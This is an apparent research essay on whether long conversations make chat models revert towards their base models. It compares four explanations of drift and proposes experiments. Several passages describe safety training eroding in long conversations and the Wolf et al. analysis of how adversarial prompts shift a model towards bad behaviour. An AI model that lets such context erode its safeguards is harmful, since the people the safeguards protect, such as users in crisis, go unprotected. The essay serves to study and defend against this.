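# Testing whether long conversations move chat models back towards their base models

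## Base models, chat models and the question of reversion

Developers build chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. They first train a neural network to continue text of every kind, which produces a **base model**. They then train the same network further to answer people as an assistant, which makes it a **chat model**. A chat model's behaviour tends to change over a long conversation. It may stop following an instruction it followed at the start, or answer a request it would have refused earlier. One proposed explanation, so far largely untested, is that the effect of the second stage weakens as the conversation grows, so the chat model goes back to continuing text much as its base model would.

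### From text prediction to an assistant

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce all of the model's text. Two models can therefore differ in their probabilities even where they produce the same words.

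**Pretraining** is the first and by far the larger stage of training. The developer runs the network over a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads, and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Predicting that token well takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes some grasp of multiplication, and that continuing a story about two colleagues competing for the same job takes some representation of what each of them knows and wants. A base model therefore learns to imitate many characters, which they call personas. It has no fixed role and will continue a sermon as readily as a quarrel.

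**Post-training** is everything the developer does after pretraining to turn the base model into a chat model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early, simple case. Hired labellers wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, a base model, to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). The labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. OpenAI used the second model's scores as the reward in a further round of training (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Producing the final model, InstructGPT, took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, and OpenAI suggested that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

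That figure is only weak evidence for a return to the base model. It helps make a return seem plausible, because the effects of so little post-training might well wear off, but even a small amount of training can have a lasting effect. Marks and colleagues also note that developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025.

A single prompt shows what post-training changes. OpenAI gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the line "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar lines, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then covering relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began an answer with "People went to the moon". GPT-3's continuation was reasonable, because on the web a line like that often appears in a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise.

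A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's guide for programmers, *Chat templates*, explains. The **chat template** is a fixed format that makes this sequence a conversation, using special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. For Google's Gemma models, *Gemma formatting and system instructions* lists one token that opens a turn, one that closes it, and labels for the user and the model. The software wraps whatever the user types in these markers, opens a turn for the model, and lets the model continue from there. Hugging Face warns that two chat models can use different templates even when they come from the same base model. A chat model's **paired base model** is the exact saved version of the base model from which the developer made it.

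The model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation. Only its input changes, because the software feeds the whole conversation back in before each reply. The **context window** is the most text that a model can take in at once. Context windows have grown much larger, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026, accepts up to a million tokens. A conversation can therefore run far longer than the exchanges on which the model learned to be an assistant.

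### Drift

**Drift** is any change in a chat model's behaviour as its context grows, whatever the cause. The first benchmark for it is dated, but its design is still instructive. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) set two copies of one chat model talking to each other, each with its own system prompt, a text at the head of the conversation that tells the model how to behave. One copy might be instructed to respond with lots of joy and the other to always reply in French. The first copy played the user and opened with a stock question, such as what the other thought of celebrity culture, and the two then exchanged messages for eight rounds.

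The researchers tested whether the second copy was still obeying its instruction at a given round by replacing the user's message in that round with a probe question and having the model answer again. A short program scored the new answer between 0 and 1. For the French instruction, the score was the probability that a language detector assigned to French. The benchmark had 100 system prompts of five kinds, including characters to play, answer formats and facts to remember, and each prompt had its own scoring program.

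Across 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 70B, with randomly paired instructions, the average score fell steadily over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 also drifted. The researchers then scored the second copy on the *first* copy's instruction. The second copy had never received that instruction and had only read the first copy's messages, but it followed the instruction more and more as the conversation went on.

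Llama 2 is an old model, and a smaller related model that Li and colleagues also examined had a context window of only 4,096 tokens. But researchers have since found drift in newer models too. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), chat models drifted from their assigned characters during dialogues that stayed well within the models' context windows.

These scores measure how closely a model follows an instruction, but not what it does when it stops following it. If the French score drops, the model may have returned to its usual English assistant style, picked up its partner's cheerful tone, or begun to continue the transcript as its base model would. Li and colleagues suspected that the opening instruction loses weight in the model's attention mechanism as the text gets longer, which is one of several competing explanations. They also blamed a more general mismatch, since developers train models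 on plain text and single exchanges but deploy them in open-ended dialogue.

### Where the idea of reversion comes from

That mismatch suggests the possibility of **reversion**, which is drift in which the chat model's output distribution (its probabilities for the next token) moves towards that of its paired base model. If a model learned to act as an assistant mostly in short exchanges, then in much longer ones it might return to continuing text, which it learned earlier and with far more training.

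Something like the base model's habit of continuing text clearly survives post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the chat template, it closed a quotation mark and continued with the technical metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that holds code, as though the request had been a line inside one. The template does not always prevent this. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of a Python script, apparently because the message looked like a placeholder in code. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which Nasr and colleagues asked a chat model to repeat one word many times, and the output eventually degenerated into text resembling pretraining data. They read this as the assistant persona "breaking down" and the model reverting to plain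 text prediction. Length clearly matters only in this last case, although a page of one repeated word is very different from an ordinary conversation.

The phrase "base model mode" comes from janus, a pseudonymous AI researcher who described the phenomenon in forum posts. In late 2024 janus supervised Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it operated a computer and ran a script that prompted another copy of itself. Each prompt imitated a command to display an existing text file, so the natural continuation was the file's contents rather than a chat model's usual reply. The output might be a vulnerable confession, a philosophical sonnet or something close to cosmic horror, depending on the file's first word. In janus's view, the post-trained model had gone back to behaving like a base model in its general character.

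The reports are vivid but hard to weigh. The imitation file had a header with the model's own name and a warning about hazardous information, so any competent predictor of text, with or without post-training, would expect something ominous to follow. The chat model may also have been only imitating a base model, copying its manner while keeping a chat model's habits, such as favouring a few answers when asked for a random number or a surname. Nobody compared the outputs with the probabilities of Claude's actual base model, and no outsider could have done so, since Anthropic does not release it.

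A similar thing happened on a larger scale in July 2026, when users found that Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, behaved oddly when sent the words "see the below" and a dash, with nothing after them. One forum report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, suggested that the model was completing an unfinished message, as a base model would. *What Claude Saw Below*, by a researcher with a background in social psychology, describes several hundred such responses. They started in mid-sentence, changed speaker without warning and moved from rejection letters to short stories. The researcher judged this behaviour to be much closer to a base model's than to an assistant's, but also found many signs of post-training. The texts were full of Claude's favourite expressions, and when Claude appeared in them as itself, it never complied with other characters' harmful requests.

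All these are observations rather than measurements, and one experiment shows how much the two can differ. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered two tasks, to be chosen by a coin toss, and cut it off just before the result. Heads meant a harmless calculation about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, it put "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured whichever result led to the task it was more inclined to take on. Its paired base model gave the two results roughly even odds. The finished sentences alone would not have revealed this difference, because "heads" is a plausible continuation. The researchers could detect it only by comparing the two models' probabilities.

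Most of these cases also don't involve a long conversation. A strange format or an unfinished message triggered the behaviour immediately, often in the first reply. These cases show that a chat model can produce text resembling a base model's, which is a precondition for reversion, but they don't show whether fifty ordinary turns make it more likely to do so.

### Why the cause matters

The practical worry is safety. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may offer an answer that goes against the safeguards.

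OpenAI has since worked on the problem. The Decoder reported the company's later figure of over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer and harder conversations, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes for risks that emerge over time. Such figures measure how often the safeguards hold, but the remedy also depends on what the model falls back on when they fail, which the figures don't measure. If the model simply loses track of a long text, the obvious remedy is training on longer conversations. If it reverts to its base model, the behaviour that emerges depends on what it learned in pretraining.

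**Alignment pretraining** means shaping the pretraining data so that the base model already predicts that AI systems will behave well. Its target is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours from which a base model draws when a prompt casts it in a particular role. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this distribution the alignment prior.

If long conversations move chat models back towards their base models, a good alignment prior would be something like a safety net. If they do not, alignment pretraining needs some other justification. Tice and colleagues cite evidence of a return to pretraining, under the name "alignment elasticity", but it concerns models that revert when developers train them further. This is poor evidence that models revert during conversations, because further training changes a model's parameters and a conversation does not.

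### The question

No published study seems to have tracked a chat model's distance from its own base model through a long conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) comes closest. It gave a test model and a reference model the same conversation history and computed the KL divergence between them at each turn, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. But it chose the reference model to represent good behaviour that keeps to the user's goal. The divergence therefore measures how far the test model has strayed from that behaviour, and gives little indication of whether it has moved towards its base model.

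Chat models can drift in a particular direction without moving towards their base models. In *Persistent Personas?*, chat models playing assigned characters came to resemble the same models with no character assigned. Their answers also became safer, the reverse of what OpenAI described. The models were apparently returning to the default assistant, which is a product of post-training.

A test of reversion must therefore compare the chat model with its paired base model on the same conversation at several lengths. It must show whether the chat model's output distribution shifts in a consistent direction as the conversation grows and, if so, whether it shifts towards the base model.

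## Four explanations of drift and what each predicts

Suppose a chat model starts a conversation with short, tidy answers and by the fiftieth turn is writing long, rambling ones. One explanation is **reversion**, in which the model has gone back to producing the rambling prose that fills its pretraining data. Another is **generic degradation**, a loss of accuracy, coherence or attention to the task that doesn't move the model towards its base model in particular. For example, the model may have lost track of a request for brevity made thousands of tokens earlier. A third is **adaptation** to the content of the conversation, if the user writes rambling messages and the model has picked up their style. The fourth is **convergence** on a habit that post-training created. Post-training may have rewarded long answers and left the model with a slight preference for them, which grew as its own replies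 filled the context.

The fiftieth reply alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. The explanations predict different changes in other things, such as the model's refusals, accuracy and distance from the base model.

### Training lengths and the case for reversion

A chat model might revert towards its base model in long conversations because developers teach it to be an assistant mostly in short ones, while its ability to handle long inputs comes from pretraining.

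Published training recipes for open models support much of this. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that most developers pretrain on shorter sequences and extend the context window late in the process, because training on long sequences is expensive. Olmo 3's extension used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger, about a third of them from long-context data. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an extension in three steps, with a trillion tokens at a sequence length of 32,000, 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000. So even a base model gets relatively little training at the greatest lengths.

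*Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a pair of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, gives unusually full figures for the stages that follow. The developers first extended the context window to 262,144 tokens. They then did the main round of supervised fine-tuning on sequences of 16,384 tokens, and only about 30,000 of its 3.7 million text examples (less than 1%) had three or more turns. Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, used at most 4,096 tokens for a request and its answer combined. The developers also added a round of fine-tuning at the full 262,144 tokens, but long text supplied just 1% of its tokens and came from synthetic exercises that a model can master without taking part in a long conversation, such as finding a fact planted among distractors.

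Long fine-tuning sequences may therefore not contain long conversations. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on sequences of 64,000 tokens, made by joining many short examples end to end. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) similarly describes combining several separate conversations in each sequence of 131,072 tokens. In the longest fine-tuning stage of *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), long visual material such as video accounted for 90.9% of the tokens and long text for 1.5%.

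The gap is narrower for models that work as agents, because a single task can fill a long context with commands and their results. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Nano at 256,000 tokens and included inputs of up to 32,000 tokens in its reinforcement learning. But *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that most recordings of models working at a command line fit within 32,768 tokens, and that fine-tuning at twice that length brought no significant gain.

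A bigger problem for the argument is that many recent base models were already trained on a great deal of assistant text. The developers of IQuest-Q1 put their data into a chat template before post-training began, and included recordings of agents at work while extending the context to 512,000 tokens, a stage that *IQuest-Q1* (2026) calls mid-training. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) trains the model, at 256,000 tokens, to predict only the assistant's turns in such recordings. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia added long examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning while extending its base model's context to a million tokens. A chat model that reverted to a checkpoint like these would still behave partly like an assistant, and users might notice very little. The argument also hardly applies to GLM 4.5, which *Olmo 3* says received its long-context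 training only after supervised fine-tuning.

### Whether short training carries over

It is mostly true that chat models are trained on short conversations, but it doesn't follow that they revert towards their base models as a conversation gets longer. What a model learns in short conversations may work just as well in long ones, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

The Apertus developers tested each stage of their smaller model on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks that require finding and combining information in long inputs. At about 256,000 tokens, the base model scored 54.8%. The score fell to 8.3% after fine-tuning on the shorter sequences, then recovered to 44.9% after the extra round at full length. Reinforcement learning raised it to 48.8% and preference training to 50.4%, although neither used long documents. The developers concluded that gains on short contexts carry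 over to long ones. The gains were less consistent on HELMET, a benchmark of more practical tasks. At 128,000 tokens, the score fell from 21.1% to 19.7% after reinforcement learning, then rose to 23.1% after preference training.

The collapse to 8.3% on long inputs, after post-training on short sequences, is closer to evidence against reversion than for it. If the effect of fine-tuning wore off with length, the chat model's score should have approached the base model's as the input grew. Instead, the gap on this measure widened from less than three points at 8,000 tokens to more than 46 points at 256,000.

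Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, traced similar damage to particular parameters. They studied models in which components that need less computation replace most of the attention layers, the parts that let a model use earlier text. Fine-tuning one of these models on worked reasoning cut its accuracy on a retrieval test at 256,000 tokens from 67.2% to 9.4%. The researchers then restored only the parameters that determine which earlier text the remaining attention layers draw on. Recall recovered and the gains in reasoning largely survived. The fine-tuned model had become worse at finding information in long texts but had kept most of what it had learned, which fits generic degradation better than a return to the base model.

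Other results are mixed. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which fine-tuning on short examples preserved long-context performance. But *LongRM* (2025) found that reward models, which score answers during training, gave poor guidance on long inputs when they had learned from short ones. This second result is perhaps more relevant, because a reward model learns to judge what makes a good answer, and that judgement did not carry over to long inputs. None of these studies measured whether an assistant's manner, or its willingness to refuse, carries over to a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

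### The case for the other three

Generic degradation could explain drift without involving the base model. An instruction may lose weight as the text grows, as Li and colleagues suspected, because a model divides a fixed total of attention among all the earlier tokens at each step. *FocuSFT* (2026) calls this attention dilution, and adds that much of the attention goes to the first few tokens whatever they contain. In one example of only 4,096 tokens, a conventionally fine-tuned model directed 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context. When the input exceeds the window on which the model trained, the model also encounters positions it has never seen, and its performance drops sharply, as Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *LongReD*. This second problem cannot explain drift that begins well inside the window, as much of it does.

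Users have also reported plain degradation. They complained mainly that the first Apertus models' output broke down in long conversations, particularly when the language changed partway through, and the developers responded by adding a measure of repetition to their tests. However, degradation need not keep getting worse. *Drift No More?* found that the divergence between a model and a well-behaved reference levelled off after some turns, whereas compounding errors would have made it keep growing.

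The case for adaptation is that language models use their context. Post-training firmly settles some matters, such as whose turn it is to write, but deliberately leaves others open, such as language, tone and subject, so that the assistant can follow a user into French or verse. A long conversation gives the model many examples to copy in these open areas. The experiment by Li and colleagues, in which one copy of a model gradually took up the instruction given to its partner, is hard to explain any other way. Adaptation also explains why drift varies by subject. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), conversations about philosophy and therapy drifted most, while those about coding stayed stable.

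Convergence works through the same copying, except that the model copies itself. By the fiftieth turn, half the turns in the context are its own. If post-training has made it favour a certain kind of opening or a certain agreeable tone, each reply with that feature makes the next one more likely to have it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found that copies of one model talking to each other settle into an end state characteristic of that model. The return to the default assistant in *Persistent Personas?* also fits this explanation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises similar work by Yan and colleagues, in which models gradually stopped following the constraints a user had set and went back to their default ways of responding.

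The four explanations can combine. Degradation might cause a model to stop following its instructions and then, with nothing else to guide it, converge on its defaults.

### A model as a mixture

One mathematical framework can describe both reversion and adaptation, and it shows that a long conversation may work against reversion. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, and study how a prompt shifts the balance between them. For reversion, the two components would be the assistant and the base model's way of continuing text.

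Before the conversation starts, the base-like component has a small weight α and the assistant has the rest, 1 − α. Each component gives any text *s* a probability, P_base(*s*) or P_assistant(*s*). Once the model has read *s*, the odds of the base-like component against the assistant are, by Bayes' rule,

odds = α/(1 − α) × P_base(*s*)/P_assistant(*s*).

The text therefore works as evidence about which component is writing. Let β be the average evidence per token, that is, the natural logarithm of the ratio P_base(*s*)/P_assistant(*s*) divided by the number of tokens. Its unit is the nat. A β of 0.01 means that the base-like component finds a typical token about 1% more probable than the assistant does. After *n* tokens the ratio is e^(β*n*), and the odds become even when

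*n* = ln((1 − α)/α)/β ≈ ln(1/α)/β.

If, for example, α = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the base-like component reaches half the total weight after about 690 tokens, or roughly a page of text, because the logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. The change is fairly abrupt, with the component's weight rising from about 2% after 300 tokens to 96% after 1,000. Making α ten times smaller delays the halfway point by only another 230 tokens.

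Wolf and colleagues measured prompt length in sentences and considered prompts an adversary had chosen to bring out bad behaviour. For Llama models they estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and ln(1/α) at 18 to 30, which puts the changeover between one and six sentences. To test this on Llama 2 13B chat, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave disagreeably, as a stand-in for the bad component, and fed its sentences to the original. The divergence between the two models shrank over the first few sentences, and the original began to produce both bad replies and attempts to avoid bad behaviour. Opening with a request for good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence.

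A long conversation need not end in reversion, even if a few sentences or a page can be enough to cause it. β is positive only when the text is more probable under the base-like component than under the assistant. Text that the assistant wrote is on average more probable under the assistant, because the expected logarithm of P_assistant(*s*)/P_base(*s*) over such text is a KL divergence, which is never negative. A transcript of good assistant turns therefore makes β negative. At −0.01 nats a token, 690 tokens cut the weight of the base-like component from one in a thousand to about one in a million, and each further good reply reduces it more.

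Wolf and colleagues prove a version of this for conversations, showing that a user who wants to corrupt the model needs extra text to offset each of its good replies. The user's messages also count as evidence. If they favour the base-like component by 0.01 nats a token, and the assistant's replies are three times as long and favour the assistant component by the same amount, the evidence averages 0.005 nats a token in favour of the assistant component, and its weight still grows.

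This account predicts that drift depends on the content of a conversation and that length alone has no effect. A million tokens leave α unchanged if both components assign them equal probability. It also predicts that two conversations of the same length can end very differently, because one reply that reads like raw web text makes another more likely.

Any model can be written as a mixture on paper, for instance by dividing its training data by source. The stronger assumption is that the components stay a certain distance apart however long the text becomes, which is doubtful for a base model and an assistant. A base model given forty competent assistant turns will predict another competent turn. As its predictions approach the assistant's, β shrinks towards zero, and even a complete takeover by the base-like component would change little that a user could see. Wolf and colleagues also had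 no way to extract a model's true components, so they used a fine-tuned copy.

Real networks may not weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires, either. The formula counts a token from the first turn as heavily as one from the last, whereas attention may favour recent text or neglect the middle. The special tokens that open each assistant turn may act as fresh evidence for the assistant. Reinforcement learning rewards whole replies, so its effect may not amount to a smaller α. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the model before post-training, which hints that post-training may do more than lower α. It may make bad behaviour rarer at first but quicker to take hold once a prompt favours it.

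Length by itself would cause reversion only if the odds had another term that grows with *n* regardless of what the text contains. Such a term could exist if, for example, assistant behaviour depends on being at context positions that post-training covered. An experimenter could look for it using uninformative filler with the same length and turn structure as a real conversation. The filler must be about equally probable under both components. A page of one repeated word would count as evidence for the base model, because it is far more typical of a broken web page than of an assistant's conversation.

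### Predictions

The table shows what each explanation, acting alone, predicts as a conversation grows longer. A chat model's divergence from its base model can fall without any reversion, because both models read and adapt to the same transcript. The spread of the output distribution, meaning how widely the model divides its probability among possible next tokens, also changes in a model that is not drifting. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that Nemotron 3 Nano predicted later tokens in large bodies of code better than earlier ones, up to a million tokens. Spread should therefore be compared with the base model's spread at the same point in the same text. The last column concerns two chat models that different developers made from one base model, and it may be the most useful for separating reversion from convergence. Reversion should make the two models more alike, while convergence should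 move each towards its own habits.

| Explanation | Divergence from the base | Spread of the output distribution | Style | Refusals | Task accuracy | Agreement between chat models made from one base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Falls because the chat model moves | Approaches the base model's, usually by widening | Fewer assistant habits; may continue as a document or another speaker | Approach the base model's rate, usually fewer | Approaches the base model's, whether higher or lower | Rises, even on different subjects |
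| Generic degradation | No consistent direction; often rises | Widens with confusion, narrows with repetition | Repetition, incoherence, forgotten instructions | Erratic, with both missed and needless refusals | Falls, possibly below the base model's | Usually falls, as errors differ |
| Adaptation to content | Depends on the content; may fall as both models adapt | Narrows if the conversation is consistent | Copies the conversation | Follow precedent: more after refusals, fewer after compliance | Holds or improves on the subject at hand | Rises on a shared transcript, falls on different ones |
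| Convergence on post-training habits | Rises, or stays high | Narrows | More of the model's own stock phrases and formats | Hold or increase if refusing is one of the habits | Mostly holds, though answers become more uniform | Falls if their post-training differed |

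## Choosing a model pair and building long contexts

Testing these predictions requires a chat model whose base model is public, long contexts that both models can process, and a way to question the chat model partway through a conversation without altering the rest of it. A poor choice of any of these can make the chat model appear to revert when it hasn't, or hide a real reversion.

### Finding a pair

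The most widely used chat models are unsuitable because their developers keep the base models private. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that when every available model is post-trained, no statistical method can separate the effect of post-training from the other differences between models.

Several open families offer exact pairs. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 of them, with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Four were from Google's Gemma 4 family, three from Mistral's Ministral 3, and seven from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used six more, including Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. But developers can release a chat model without its base. *Olmo 3* notes that Qwen3 32B has no public base model, and the larger models in the newest Qwen generations also lack one. For now, this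 limits the test to fairly small models. It also helps to record the exact version of each file, because developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) does this with a hash for every checkpoint.

The base model must be able to handle contexts as long as the chat model can. In *Think Twice* (2026), one of the Metis-1.6 base models had been trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Its average loss near the end of 131,072-token documents was 5.735 nats per token, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 310. After further pretraining on 18 billion tokens of long documents, that loss fell to 1.614 nats, or about 1 in 5, while loss within the original 4,096-token window barely changed. A chat model paired with the unextended version would seem to move away from its base as the context grew, simply because the base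 model's predictions got much worse.

The base model should therefore have had its context window extended before chat training. *Instella* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers extended the window from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens only after chat training, so its original base is no use for long contexts. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 are better candidates because their developers extended the base models first, Olmo 3's to about 65,000 tokens. Even with these models, the experiment should stay inside the window. *Jet-Long* (2026) tested ways of stretching Qwen3 models beyond their native 32,000 tokens, and even with its own method, the 8-billion-parameter chat model's score on the RULER benchmark fell from 77.5% at 32,000 tokens to 68.9% at 128,000.

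Many recent base models were trained on some assistant text, which is hard to avoid when the test needs long contexts. Olmo 3's developers added instructions and worked reasoning in the training stage just before the long-context extension, so an earlier checkpoint would contain less of it but could not handle long contexts. Such text can visibly affect how a base model behaves. Oh and colleagues tested eight base models on a benchmark of calls to outside software, using the format meant for chat models. Six scored zero, while the other two, both from Qwen3.5, already produced usable calls.

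Newer pairs can still differ enough to compare. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Base models generally did better than the chat models made from them, and the difference grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The difference is still small, but a larger one makes it easier to see a chat model move back towards its base model.

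### What intermediate checkpoints add

A long conversation might move a chat model only part of the way back to its base model. If it undid only the effect of reinforcement learning, the model would come to resemble its own checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning, which is still an assistant. An experimenter with only the base model for comparison might see a small move towards it and conclude that the chat model was reverting to pretrained behaviour. An experimenter who also has the intermediate checkpoints can score the same text with the model from each stage of training and see which one the chat model approaches.

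OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5 and Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1, all have public checkpoints from several stages of post-training. So does Instella-MoE, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). Olmo 3 7B is especially useful because its developers trained three lines of models from the same base: one for reasoning, one for conversation and one with reinforcement learning alone. If long contexts cause reversion, the three should become more alike as the context grows. Comparing models that different developers trained from the same base would be a stronger test. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 8B, which starts from a Qwen3 base, could be compared with Qwen's own chat model.

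Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, have already compared training stages at two lengths of history, but only for cooperation. They tested seven model families, each with a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a final version trained further. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in games where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff but benefits the group, such as contributing to a shared pool. The models could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. On average, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points in the final versions.

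The chat models already cooperated less than their bases, so the longer history moved them further from the bases, which is the opposite of what reversion predicts. Most of the effect was present after supervised fine-tuning. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and forty rounds of a game are very different from a conversation. Each model also played against its own copies, so the histories differed between models.

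### Giving both models the same format

A base model has no chat template and no token that reliably ends its turn. Oh and colleagues therefore gave base models a plain transcript with headings for the user, the assistant and the results of commands, and stopped the model as soon as it began to write someone else's part. On the benchmark of software calls, the base models' average success rate was 15.6% with this setup, up from 5.6% with the chat template of their post-trained versions. The chat models did worse with the plain format.

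A difference between a chat model in its template and a base model reading plain text could therefore come from the format alone. To avoid this, Laubrock gave both models the same plain prompt and treated any comparison across formats as confounded. For long conversations, it would be better to run both models in both formats, because the markers that open each turn may help keep a chat model acting as an assistant. If a chat model drifted only in the plain format, users would never encounter the drift.

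### Where long contexts come from

Logs of real chats have the most realistic content, but people choose when to stop, so conversations that reach a hundred turns probably differ from shorter ones in subject and mood. Comparing short logs with long ones would mix those differences with the effect of length. Cutting one long conversation at several points is safer, although its subject may still change between those points.

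Long transcripts of agents at work are easier to obtain. Much of their text is code, error messages and file contents, so they resemble both pretraining data and the tasks on which developers train agents. Results from them may not apply to long personal conversations, such as one about a divorce.

A second chat model can play the user, so an experimenter can produce any number of conversations on a chosen subject. But the simulated user may drift too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that training for socially desirable answers may pull models away from less agreeable characters. If a hostile user has become friendlier by the fortieth turn, a change in the assistant's behavior could be due to the user's tone rather than the conversation's length.

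Synthetic padding gives the most control but is the least realistic. It can be meaningless text, repeated generic exchanges or unrelated documents, cut to any length. **Length-matched filler** is padding with the same length and turn structure as a real context, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the content.

The experimenter must also choose the source of the assistant's turns. In ordinary use a model reads its own earlier replies, and convergence requires this. But if two models each write their own replies, they soon have different transcripts to read. A shared transcript removes that difference, but it makes at least one model continue from text it would not have generated. Liu and colleagues used both designs, including tests in which every checkpoint read the same record of past rounds.

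The choice of who writes the assistant's replies could decide whether an experiment finds reversion. On the mixture account, a chat model's own replies strengthen the assistant component, whereas another model's replies may strengthen it less or even weaken it. An experiment that used only transcripts from other models might therefore find more reversion than users would see. The best design is probably to have the chat model write a transcript, give the base model the same transcript, and repeat the comparison with one written by a third model.

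### Varying one thing at a time

In an ordinary conversation, the number of tokens, the number of turns and the amount of meaningful content all grow together. This makes it hard to tell the explanations of drift apart, because reversion may depend on length alone, while adaptation depends on content and convergence depends on how many replies the model can copy. Each turn also adds more template markers. The comparisons below would separate these effects. The figures are examples, and all fit within Olmo 3's context window.

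| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Filler of 8,000 tokens and of 32,000 tokens, each in 40 turns | Length | Kind of content, number of turns |
| A real conversation and filler, each of 32,000 tokens in 40 turns | Content | Length, number of turns |
| Filler of 32,000 tokens in 10 turns and in 100 turns | Number of turns | Length, kind of content |
| A real conversation in order and with its exchanges shuffled | Order of events | Length, number of turns, vocabulary |
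| The same tasks with replies by the chat model and by another model | Author of the replies | Tasks, approximate length |

### ContextEcho

Most earlier studies of drift used scripted chats of a few dozen turns at most. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead collected 57 recorded sessions of real work from 29 volunteers. The volunteers had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands for the user. The session the researchers studied most closely contained 9,643 messages.

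Their method lets the researchers ask a question without affecting the rest of the session. At a chosen point, they copy the session, add an unrelated question to the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. They can repeat this later in the session, which will contain no record of the earlier question. In a second copy, they replace the session with meaningless text in the style of "lorem ipsum", matched in length and turn structure, and end with the same question.

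The 25 questions cover the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and views on coding. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0 to 3 without knowing which context came before it. An answer gets 3 if it disclaims personal preferences, as the developers presumably intended, and 0 if it makes a firm personal claim with no qualification. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said after filler that it had no favourite programming language in the way humans do, but late in the real session it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant". The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session, so a positive gap means the real session made the model less like the standard assistant.

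The researchers tested 23 models from 10 organisations on the main session, using the five questions about coding. Seventeen lost at least 0.30 points on the 3-point scale, including Kimi K2.6, which had a gap of +1.00 but was tested at only one point. Among the other 22 models, which were tested at all 12 chosen points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was trained to reason predicted the result. Simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, showed almost no gap, so the session had not damaged the models' answers in general.

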